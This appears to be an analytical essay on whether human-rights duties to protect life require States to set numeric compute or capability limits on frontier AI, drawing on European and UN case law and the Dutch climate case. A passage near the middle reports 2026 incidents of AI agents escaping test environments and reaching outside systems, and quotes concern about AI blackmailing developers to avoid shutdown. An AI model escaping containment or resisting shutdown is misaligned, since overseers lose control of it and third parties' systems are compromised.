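# Numeric limits on AI compute and capability, and the legal duty to protect against risk

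## Numbers in law and duties to protect

Human rights law requires a State to refrain from harming people and to take steps to protect them from serious dangers, including those that private companies create. Lawyers call the duty to protect a positive duty. Because of it, a government can break the law by doing nothing about a polluting factory that it neither owns nor runs.

Advanced AI raises the question of what such a duty would require when the danger comes from software. The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments worry most that future models may help attackers make cyber-weapons or even biological weapons, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which discusses how States could oversee these firms.

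A State that accepts the duty has several tools. It can require developers to get a licence before training a very large model. It can send inspectors. It can define a prohibition in words, for instance by outlawing the release of any model that gives a novice real help with a nerve agent. Or it can set a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. The legal question is whether the positive duty requires a numeric limit or whether a State can discharge it with the other tools. There is some precedent for this question, since courts in climate cases have asked governments for numbers.

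### Five kinds of number

People use the phrase "numeric limit" for rules with very different effects. Take an imaginary country whose bridges are cracking under heavy lorries.

A parliament might require a special licence and a yearly brake test for any lorry heavier than 7.5 tonnes. This is a **trigger threshold**, a number above which extra obligations apply but the activity remains lawful. If parliament instead bans every lorry heavier than 40 tonnes from the roads, it has set a **cap**, a number above which the activity is unlawful even with a licence and a brake test.

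Suppose engineers then find that the total weekly load is damaging one old bridge, though no single lorry does much harm. Parliament could allow 20,000 tonnes of freight across that bridge each week and let the hauliers divide it. This limit is a **budget**, a fixed total that several actors must share or that one actor must spread over several years. The budget can run out before the week ends even if a haulier respects the cap on every trip.

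A **target** is a number that a government commits to reaching by a set date, such as a quarter less road freight by 2035. If freight has not fallen by that much in 2035, the government has failed. The target itself places no obligation on drivers or hauliers, so the government needs another rule to change what they do.

Last, parliament could forbid the sale of any lorry able to haul more than 40 tonnes, even to a buyer who never loads more than ten. The weighbridge would not help enforce this rule, because somebody would have to test how much the lorry could haul. The equivalent in AI is a **capability limit**, a rule that forbids building or releasing a system that can do more than a stated task or score above a stated level. Only the version with a score is strictly numeric, because the other defines what is banned in words.

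The same figure can be a trigger in one statute and a cap in another, so a reader can learn very little from the figure alone about how strict a law is.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

Most of the numbers in AI policy measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step such as one multiplication. Laws that use training compute refer to this total, which is easy to confuse with the speed of hardware, because chip makers quote that in FLOP per second. For example, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, and a week at that speed adds up to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

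For a language model, anyone who knows two quantities can estimate the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the factor of six. For each token, the model first runs forward to make a prediction, which takes about two FLOP per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training program then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of six. If the developer puts the same text through the model several times, every pass counts towards the training compute.

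So a model with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.3 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

which happens to be the figure above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

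The formula is easy to misapply to a mixture-of-experts model, which splits much of its network into sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters belong in the calculation, because idle ones do no arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters. Using all 1.6 trillion would give 3.2 × 10^26, roughly 33 times too much.

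The correct estimate is 3 percent below the European threshold, well within the Commission's tolerance. It also omits the later stages of training, which the Commission counts. These published numbers therefore do not establish whether the model exceeds the threshold.

### Why lawmakers count compute

The main attraction of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and they have to do so anyway to budget for chips. Regulating by capability would be more direct, as Belfield concedes, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then somebody may have misused or stolen the model.

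Compute is also fairly easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from figures it already has, and Heim and Koessler point out that the company renting out the chips can check how heavily a customer used them without seeing the model's design or training data. They also think the measure is hard to cheat. A developer might tune a model to score lower on a particular test without reducing its real abilities, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

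Compute limits are useful only if compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler defend that link through a series of imperfect correlations. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that capabilities are already an imperfect guide to risk and that compute is one step further removed.

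The number of parties involved is also small. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most university groups and small start-ups cannot pay that, so a rule with a high threshold does not affect them. Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps further up the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods on the export-control list for nuclear technology.

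"Few actors" needs qualifying, though. The cloud companies that own the chips are not always the ones training frontier models, and Epoch AI notes that a good deal of AI compute lies outside the top laboratories. The group above any fixed number also grows. OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2023, was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by June 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30. The first above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and an extrapolation of the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. As the group grows, a number used as a trigger gives the regulator more cases to handle, while one used as a cap forbids more and more of what developers would otherwise do.

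### What a threshold is for

The fullest official discussion of why a legislature would want such numbers comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to those who exceed it. Thresholds are meant to keep regulation proportionate. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

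Every numeric threshold is a compromise, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold applies at a single point, so a bank with $249 billion in assets avoids the extra supervision that begins at $250 billion, though it is hardly any safer than a bank at the threshold. A threshold must also use something measurable, and the underlying danger may not be. Bommasani and colleagues refer to "pragmatic compromises" between what ought to attract scrutiny and what a regulator can count in practice.

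For AI they compare four things one might count:

- features of the company, such as its number of employees;
- the cost of the model, which is where compute belongs;
- the model's own test results;
- its reach, for example the number of users.

By default, they advise choosing the metric that fits the policy's aim, but each metric has practical problems. Headcount would miss small firms with influential models (they name DeepSeek). Test results measure the danger much more directly, but they are available only once the model exists, and user numbers come later still. They also ask whether an outsider can check the figure. A New York law on AI let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance". They conclude that regulators should not rely on compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. Whichever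 metric is chosen, the law should allow regulators to change both the metric and its value later.

One of Heim and Koessler's examples does not fit their own definition. The American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million, is a cap rather than a trigger for more scrutiny. The slip is small, but the case for counting compute depends heavily on which of the two a number is used for. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should carry only light and provisional consequences, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. A ban is about as strict as a requirement gets, so their argument for compute as a filter gives little direct support to a compute cap, and someone who wants the cap has to argue for it separately.

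### Who owes the duty and who would obey the cap

Discussions of AI limits often confuse the State's obligations with those of developers. The positive duty binds the State, whereas a cap, if the State enacted one, would bind developers. A developer that trained too large a model would break the cap but would not thereby breach the State's duty. The State can also breach its duty while every developer obeys the law, perhaps because the legislature never passed an adequate one.

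The five kinds of number divide along this line too. The AI versions below are invented, and so are their figures.

| Kind of number | An AI version | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger threshold | Whoever trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must notify the regulator and test the model | The developer |
| Cap | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP | The developer |
| Budget | All training runs in the country may use 10^28 FLOP a year between them | Developers jointly, or the State if a treaty sets the total |
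| Target | By 2030 the government will halve the yearly compute that goes into frontier training | The State |
| Capability limit | Nobody may release a model that scores above 60 percent on a set test of hacking skill | The developer |

The State's duty to protect people implies that developers must stay below 10^27 FLOP only if nothing short of that cap would protect people well enough. Belfield's proposals include several measures a State could try first. Developers would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Regulators could go on to require approval in advance, audit data centres, and decide whether a finished model may go on the market. Belfield uses a compute threshold to determine which training runs these rules cover,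 but a developer above the threshold can still go ahead if it satisfies the regulator. Under his separate proposals for States, an international agency would certify each country's rules, and a country without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips.

AI laws so far use numbers mainly to trigger duties. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the United States' Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set one of 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds were used to impose duties such as notifying the authorities and reporting on tests, but neither made it unlawful to train a larger model.

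## What a duty to protect life requires of a State

The most detailed case law on the duty to protect life comes from Europe. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 member States of the Council of Europe, begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." People who claim to be victims of a breach can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying their national courts.

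The *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) is the European Court of Human Rights registry's summary of the Court's judgments, and it does not bind the judges. It splits the positive duty into a duty to provide a regulatory framework and a duty to take preventive operational measures. The second duty requires the authorities to use their powers against a particular danger. The two duties have different tests, and a claim about advanced AI has a much better chance under the framework duty.

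### Known threats to identified people

The operational duty goes back to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with one of his pupils, and in 1988 he shot the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police had received enough warnings to stop him. Under the test in *Osman v. United Kingdom*, a State breaches this duty only if:

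- the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to life;
- the risk threatened one or more identified individuals;
- it came from the criminal acts of a third party;
- the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have averted it.

The family lost on Article 2, although the Court found a breach of their separate right to have a court hear their claim.

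Later judgments kept the test strict. Police have limited resources and cannot predict everything people do, so the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. The duty is also an obligation of means, which a State can satisfy even when the victim dies. Judges ask whether the authorities assessed the risk properly and responded adequately to what they knew at the time.

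The Court has relaxed the requirement of identified victims in a few settings, such as murders by convicts on prison leave, but in those cases the authorities still knew who might be dangerous. The test would suit a government that learns someone plans to use an AI model to attack a particular hospital, but it fits poorly with a training run whose dangers may be years away and would affect everybody.

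### Rules for dangerous activities

The framework duty depends less on what officials knew of particular victims, because it concerns rules that should exist before anyone can tell who will be hurt. The leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a rubbish tip. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a 1991 report found that the area did not comply with national regulations and that residents faced several hazards. In 1993 a methane explosion at the tip caused a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine of his family. The Court found that Turkey had breached Article 2.

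According to the summary of the judgment in InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the duty applies to any public or private activity that may endanger life, and with greater force to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. The State must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of such dangerous activities. The regulations must require those involved to take practical steps to protect people. They must also provide for the public's right to information and include procedures for finding technical faults and human errors.

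For AI, Belfield's proposals would provide much of this, and the security rules would presumably have to protect finished models from theft. A regulator could include a number in any of these rules, but the Court's formula does not mention one.

The Court has applied similar reasoning to firearms. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), the police had failed to take a gun from a student who went on to kill people at a school. His internet posts contained no specific threat, but they cast doubt on his fitness to own the weapon. The Court said the State had to maintain and rigorously apply a system of safeguards against the misuse of firearms because they carry a high inherent risk to life. This case may be a better comparison for AI misuse than the rubbish tip, because a person caused the harm by misusing a lawful product.

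Under the framework duty, a State that authorises a dangerous activity must use rules and sufficient control to reduce the risk to a reasonable minimum. If damage still occurs, the State is in breach only if the rules or the control were insufficient. An individual's carelessness or an unlucky chain of events does not by itself put the State in breach.

A flaw in the rules may not be enough either. In cases about hospitals, the Court asks whether the flaw harmed the patient, so most claims about bad regulation follow an accident. Nobody could bring such a claim after extinction. The Court hears some complaints about risks that have not materialised, but in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, its 2024 climate ruling, it required a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to a specific applicant's life, with some closeness in time. Someone who wanted to complain about future AI systems under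 Article 2 would have to show such a threat before the Court considered whether the regulation was adequate.

### The margin of appreciation

A claimant also faces the **margin of appreciation**, the latitude the Court leaves a State in choosing how to comply with its duty. In principle, the State chooses the practical measures, and the margin is wide in difficult social and technical fields. A State that fails to apply one measure required by its own law may still fulfil the duty by other means.

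In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), cancer patients wanted access to an experimental drug that Bulgaria had not authorised. The Court held that Article 2 did not require the State to regulate access to such drugs in any particular way.

*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) is the best evidence that the duty still constrains States despite this latitude, which could otherwise make it nearly useless for a subject as technical as AI. Mudslides killed people in the Russian town of Tyrnauz in 2000, after the authorities had left damaged defences unrepaired and set up no warning posts. The Court repeated that Russia could choose its own methods, but found a breach of Article 2 because the authorities had taken no adequate measures of any kind.

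The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether the authorities obeyed national law, what studies they carried out and how complex the problem was. A State with no rules for frontier AI and no serious assessment of its dangers would therefore be vulnerable to a claim. A State that had commissioned studies, licensed developers and inspected them would be much harder to fault. It would be harder still to persuade the Court that such a State should have chosen a compute cap, or set the cap at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27.

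### General Comment 36

The main worldwide treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 6 protects life. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors compliance with the treaty. Its General Comment 36, published in 2019, interprets Article 6. General comments carry considerable weight in interpreting the treaty, but they do not bind a State as a Strasbourg judgment does.

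*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies heavily on this document, which supports its argument better than the European cases do. The document requires States to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life". This duty applies even if the threat is not immediate and the victims cannot be identified. A State can breach the article even if nobody dies. The Committee's list of relevant dangers includes industrial accidents, traffic, disease and pollution, so the danger need not come from a criminal. For environmental threats, the Committee also endorses a precautionary approach.

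"Reasonably foreseeable" is a lower threshold than "real and immediate", but the Committee has not defined it precisely. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), Indigenous people from the low-lying Torres Strait Islands complained that Australia had done too little about climate change. The Committee considered a threat to life 10 to 15 years away, and Druzin and colleagues cite the case for this point. The islanders won on their rights to home, family and culture but lost on the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. Long-range dangers may therefore come within Article 6, but a long lead time also gives the State a defence.

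### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest legal argument that States must regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. It has roughly these steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody can put a reliable probability on this, but experts generally do not put it at zero.
2. International law contains a precautionary principle. Faced with threats of serious or irreversible damage, States may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective preventive measures.
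3. The principle applies to dangerous technologies as well as to the environment.
4. It obliges States to act, and does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life includes a positive duty to protect people from private companies, and precaution is part of that duty when the threat is grave but uncertain.
6. States must therefore regulate AI's extinction risk without waiting for proof.

The first step of the argument relies on two familiar worries about AI: developers might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, or a system might pursue its assigned goal in ways nobody intended. It also relies on a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey helps show that the concern is respectable, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, since a catastrophe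 on that scale need not kill everyone.

The wording in the second step comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, an environmental text that does not bind States as a treaty does. Druzin and colleagues cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, to extend the principle in the third step. They acknowledge that a WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law, and that some scholars confine it to the environment.

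The fourth step is also disputed. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence of States that sponsor companies exploring the deep seabed. It held that these States must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The jurist James Crawford describes a weaker reading, in which precaution only justifies regulation that a State has already chosen. Under that reading, precaution would help a government defend an AI law against a trade complaint, but nobody could use it to compel the government to pass one.

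The argument may not need these two steps. The Strasbourg cases and General Comment 36 already oblige States to regulate dangerous activities by private companies, whether or not precaution is a general principle of law. Precaution matters mainly because it lowers how much proof of danger a claimant must produce before the duty begins. On this point, Druzin and colleagues overstate what their European examples show. They describe *Öneryıldız* and a case about a reservoir as applying to threats that had yet to materialise, but both judgments followed disasters. Another of their authorities, *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), does refer explicitly to precaution, but the Court decided it under the right to private and family life.

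Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only that States must regulate. Druzin and colleagues expressly leave the form of regulation outside their article and invite others to examine it. Licensing is regulation just as a compute cap is, so a claim that the duty requires a cap needs further premises. The Rio wording may even work against a cap, because it calls for cost-effective measures. A government could cite it to defend a cheaper measure that protected people equally well.

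In one passage they go further and consider it logical to shift the burden of proof to developers and to keep AI products off the market until their potential effects, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Taken literally, this might block the release of every frontier model. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. A rule about the market would also not cover harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

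### Uncertainty and foreseeability

The main objection is that scientists do not agree on how probable an AI catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues discuss one critic, the law professor John McGinnis, who contrasts the certain benefits of AI with a speculative danger and would postpone regulation until governments know more. They reply that proof could come too late. A representative of small island States made the same point in climate negotiations in 1991, saying, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, on whom critics of precaution often rely, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability.

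That answers the demand for certainty, but evidence is still needed, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would create a legal duty. The legal sources that Druzin and colleagues cite refer to plausible indications, or to serious scientific information about a possible risk. The uncertainty about AI also differs from that in the Turkish case. The Turkish authorities did not know when the rubbish tip might explode, but no one doubted that methane explodes. With AI, experts disagree about whether the extinction mechanism exists at all.

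Whether a risk is foreseeable depends on what the State knew or should have known, so a government's own statements are especially useful evidence. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An American government plan for AI research, updated the same year, listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks. A State that has made such a statement will find it hard to argue later that it was unaware of the risk.

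More evidence emerged in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped an isolated testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general then demanded that evidence be preserved. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) described the intruder as a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic, Meta and other companies disclosed similar incidents during testing, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

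On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concern about an existential risk (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines, and he asked for independent verification. His examples describe a prohibited kind of AI without giving a score or compute figure. The same month, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

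Türk's statement is useful as a warning, but it is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because he relied on the views of people inside the industry. It also binds no one, and The Next Web points out that the Human Rights Council cannot bind States. The incidents carry more weight because they happened and the developers disclosed them, but they demonstrate unauthorised hacking, which is far less serious than human extinction.

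The legal claim therefore depends heavily on the size of the alleged harm. After July 2026 a government could hardly argue that serious cyber-attacks by AI agents were unforeseeable, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill. A claim based on that danger fits General Comment 36 and the framework duty reasonably well. If the alleged harm is extinction, the claim relies much more on precaution, and a court could reject it without denying that States must regulate frontier AI for more ordinary reasons.

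### Harm across borders

A State's duty to protect life may extend to people abroad, though States might dispute this. The question matters because developers in a few countries may endanger people everywhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in a 2017 advisory opinion that a State can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the activity that caused it began on the State's territory or under its control. General Comment 36 similarly extends to activities whose effects on life abroad are direct and reasonably foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues think the principle clearly covers AI.

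It is much less clear in Europe that a State owes this duty to people abroad. The Convention protects people within a State's jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), young people from Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of many countries. The European Court of Human Rights refused to accept that the other States' control over emissions gave them jurisdiction over the applicants. A French resident who sued Britain over a British AI developer would probably fail for the same reason.

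This problem matters less for extinction, because an event that killed everyone would also kill the people of the State where the developer works, and that State owes them a duty regardless of what it owes foreigners. A State with no frontier developers of its own is a harder case. It can regulate what companies sell and run on its territory and press other governments to act, but it cannot stop a training run in California. Since the law does not impose an impossible burden, the State's duty presumably extends only to measures it can take.

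### The United States

Many of the leading AI developers are American, and the United States accepts less of this doctrine than almost any other democracy. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers received repeated reports that a father was abusing his son but left the boy with him. The father then beat the four-year-old so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the due process clause restrains the government from harming people but does not generally require it to protect them from private violence. The main exception is for people in State custody.

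Under *Osman*, judges in Strasbourg ask what the authorities knew and whether they responded reasonably, whereas an American constitutional claim generally fails before a court reaches those questions. Congress can regulate AI, but someone who asked a court to order it to do so on this ground would almost certainly lose.

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, and there is an argument that its inaction on AI breaches Article 6. The Human Rights Committee reads that article as requiring protection from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that companies create. The government acknowledged an existential risk from AI in its own 2023 research plan, and OpenAI and its rivals were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence. The government was well able to license and supervise AI developers. On this view, it failed to take adequate preventive measures because it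 did not seriously regulate AI.

The argument that the government knew of the risk is fairly strong, because a White House office issued the plan, but one sentence in a research strategy is not an official finding that the danger is likely. ChatGPT's release made people take advanced AI seriously, but it did not show that anyone's death was close. That makes it harder to accept the argument, which supporters sometimes add, that the release made the risk real and immediate enough to meet the stricter European test as well.

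Another objection is that such a duty would be extremely onerous because it would require the United States to prevent every death in the world that it could. Due diligence requires only reasonable measures, which answers much of this objection. But the United States also disputes the Committee's view that the Covenant applies to people outside American territory, and it has protested against the extension to private companies.

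Enforcement is even weaker. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared that the main articles were not self-executing, so American courts will not apply them directly without legislation from Congress. It has also not joined the Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain to the Committee. It accepts complaints from other States, but one of them would have to be willing to bring the case, and the Committee could not impose sanctions. The argument may embarrass an American government, but nobody has a practical way to use it to obtain an order, let alone one that specifies a compute limit.

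### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have also begun to write treaty duties specifically for AI. The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but complain that it does not specifically address extinction.

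The treaty requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 16, they must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and these should reflect how severe and probable the harm is. The drafters kept the principles general so that States could apply them flexibly.

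The treaty's scope is narrower than its title suggests. Its main obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also address the risks from other companies' activities, but may choose its own measures. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is generally exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption could cover much of a frontier training run, although the escapes of 2026 suggest that the exception for testing may matter more than the drafters expected.

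Article 16(4) comes closest to a limit. Each party must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that makes this assessment in good faith may decide against a ban. The clause also concerns uses, so it would apply more naturally to mass surveillance than to a compute cap, which restricts how a developer makes a model regardless of its later use. The treaty does not prevent a party from adopting such a cap under its own law, but it contains no figure for compute, for capability or for the probability of harm at which a government must intervene.

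## Why climate law came to require a number

Courts have been more demanding about greenhouse gases than about some other dangers, such as methane in a Turkish rubbish tip, for which the European Court of Human Rights never specified a safe level. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by a stated percentage. Switzerland lost *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) in the European Court of Human Rights partly because it had never calculated how much carbon dioxide it could still emit. These two rulings turned a general duty to protect people into a duty to quantify, so anyone who argues that States must cap AI compute will rely heavily on them.

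### How Dutch judges arrived at 25 percent

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation that campaigns for faster climate action, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about its emissions. It asked for a cut of 40 percent, or at least 25 percent, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In 2015 the District Court ordered the 25 percent cut, relying on the duty of care in Dutch civil law. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2018 but relied on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights and on Article 8, which protects private and family life. The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal.

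No treaty obliged the Netherlands to cut its emissions by 25 percent. The judges derived the figure in roughly five steps:

1. Scientists and governments agreed that warming of more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level would be dangerous.
2. To have a reasonable chance of avoiding that, the world had to keep greenhouse gases below 450 parts per million in the atmosphere in 2100.
3. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a scenario for staying within that limit. Developed countries would cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020 and by 80 to 95 percent by 2050.
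4. The Netherlands is a developed country with high emissions per person, and it gave no good reason for doing less than the group.
5. Choosing a point within the range was a matter for the government, so the courts could order only the lowest figure.

The third step contains a judgment about fairness, because the scenario divides emissions cuts between richer and poorer countries. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands did not make that division itself, but noted that governments had repeatedly endorsed the range at UN climate conferences, from Bali in 2007 to Paris in 2015. Those decisions were not binding, but under the Strasbourg Court's method of interpretation, a view widely shared among States can help settle what the Convention requires.

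The government disputed the fourth step, arguing that the range applied to developed countries as a group and that the European Union had agreed on 20 percent for its members together. The judges replied that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own part. Countries may agree that one will do more so that another can do less, but the Netherlands did not claim to have made such a deal about the 25 to 40 percent range. The country also could not excuse itself on the ground that its emissions were a tiny share of the world's, because every country could say something similar and then none would have to act.

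The government's own record badly weakened its case. Until 2011 it had aimed for a cut of 30 percent, and in 2009 its environment minister had told parliament that 25 to 40 percent was necessary to keep the 2°C limit within reach. It then lowered its target to the European 20 percent without giving a scientific reason. That target was also hard to reconcile with its plans for later years. The government had set a target of 95 percent for 2050 and drawn a straight line back from it to get 49 percent for 2030. The Court of Appeal observed that the same line gave 28 percent for 2020.

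The order set the State a target and left it to choose the measures. The judges also said that the size of a country's contribution is normally a political question, and that a court may set a minimum only in clear-cut cases.

At the time of the 2018 appeal, forecasters expected Dutch emissions in 2020 to be about 23 percent below their 1990 level, with a margin of 19 to 27 percent. The actual cut was roughly a quarter, so the State more or less met the target. But the pandemic shut down much of the economy that year, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed.

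### Why an end date is not enough

Both sides accepted that emissions had to fall by 80 to 95 percent by 2050. The Dutch government's most interesting defence was that it could therefore cut them slowly before 2020 and speed up afterwards.

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for hundreds of years, so warming depends mainly on the total amount that people have emitted. A promise to stop emitting on a certain date does little to limit that total.

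Take two imaginary countries that each emit 40 units a year and promise to reach zero in 25 years. The first reduces its emissions in a straight line, so its total is the area of a triangle:

½ × 40 × 25 = 500 units.

The second carries on at 40 units for 15 years and then cuts to zero over the last ten:

(40 × 15) + (½ × 40 × 10) = 600 + 200 = 800 units.

| Year | First country: yearly emissions | First country: total so far | Second country: yearly emissions | Second country: total so far |
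|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 180 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 24 | 320 | 40 | 400 |
| 15 | 16 | 420 | 40 | 600 |
| 20 | 8 | 480 | 20 | 750 |
| 25 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 800 |

Both countries keep their promise, yet the second emits 60 percent more. Suppose each can safely emit at most 500 units. The second country reaches that limit after twelve and a half years, halfway through the period, without yet having missed its target.

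A **carbon budget** is the total that a country, or the world, may still emit if warming is to stay below a given level. Unlike the end date, it distinguishes between the two countries. Interim targets also help, because they force a country to start cutting earlier. But they fix emissions only in particular years, so a government could meet one with a sudden cut at the last moment.

Delay also makes the later cuts steeper. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on warnings from the UN Environment Programme that late action would be more difficult, more expensive and riskier. The Dutch government had not explained how it would catch up, beyond saying that there were "certainly possibilities". The judges used the idea of a budget to reject this defence, but they still enforced a target for a single year. In the Swiss case, the lack of a budget was part of the complaint.

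### KlimaSeniorinnen and the duty to quantify

An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, and four individual women complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court dismissed the four individual complaints. Heatwaves had affected the four women's lives, but the women had not shown an exceptional need for personal protection that ordinary precautions could not meet. The association could still sue on behalf of its members, even if none of them would have qualified alone.

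The Court then decided the case under Article 8, not under the right to life. It found that Article 8 includes a right to "effective protection by the State authorities from serious adverse effects of climate change" on people's life, health, well-being and quality of life. States must therefore adopt rules and measures capable of limiting climate change, and apply them in practice. Each State should reach net neutrality, removing as much greenhouse gas as it emits, within about three decades.

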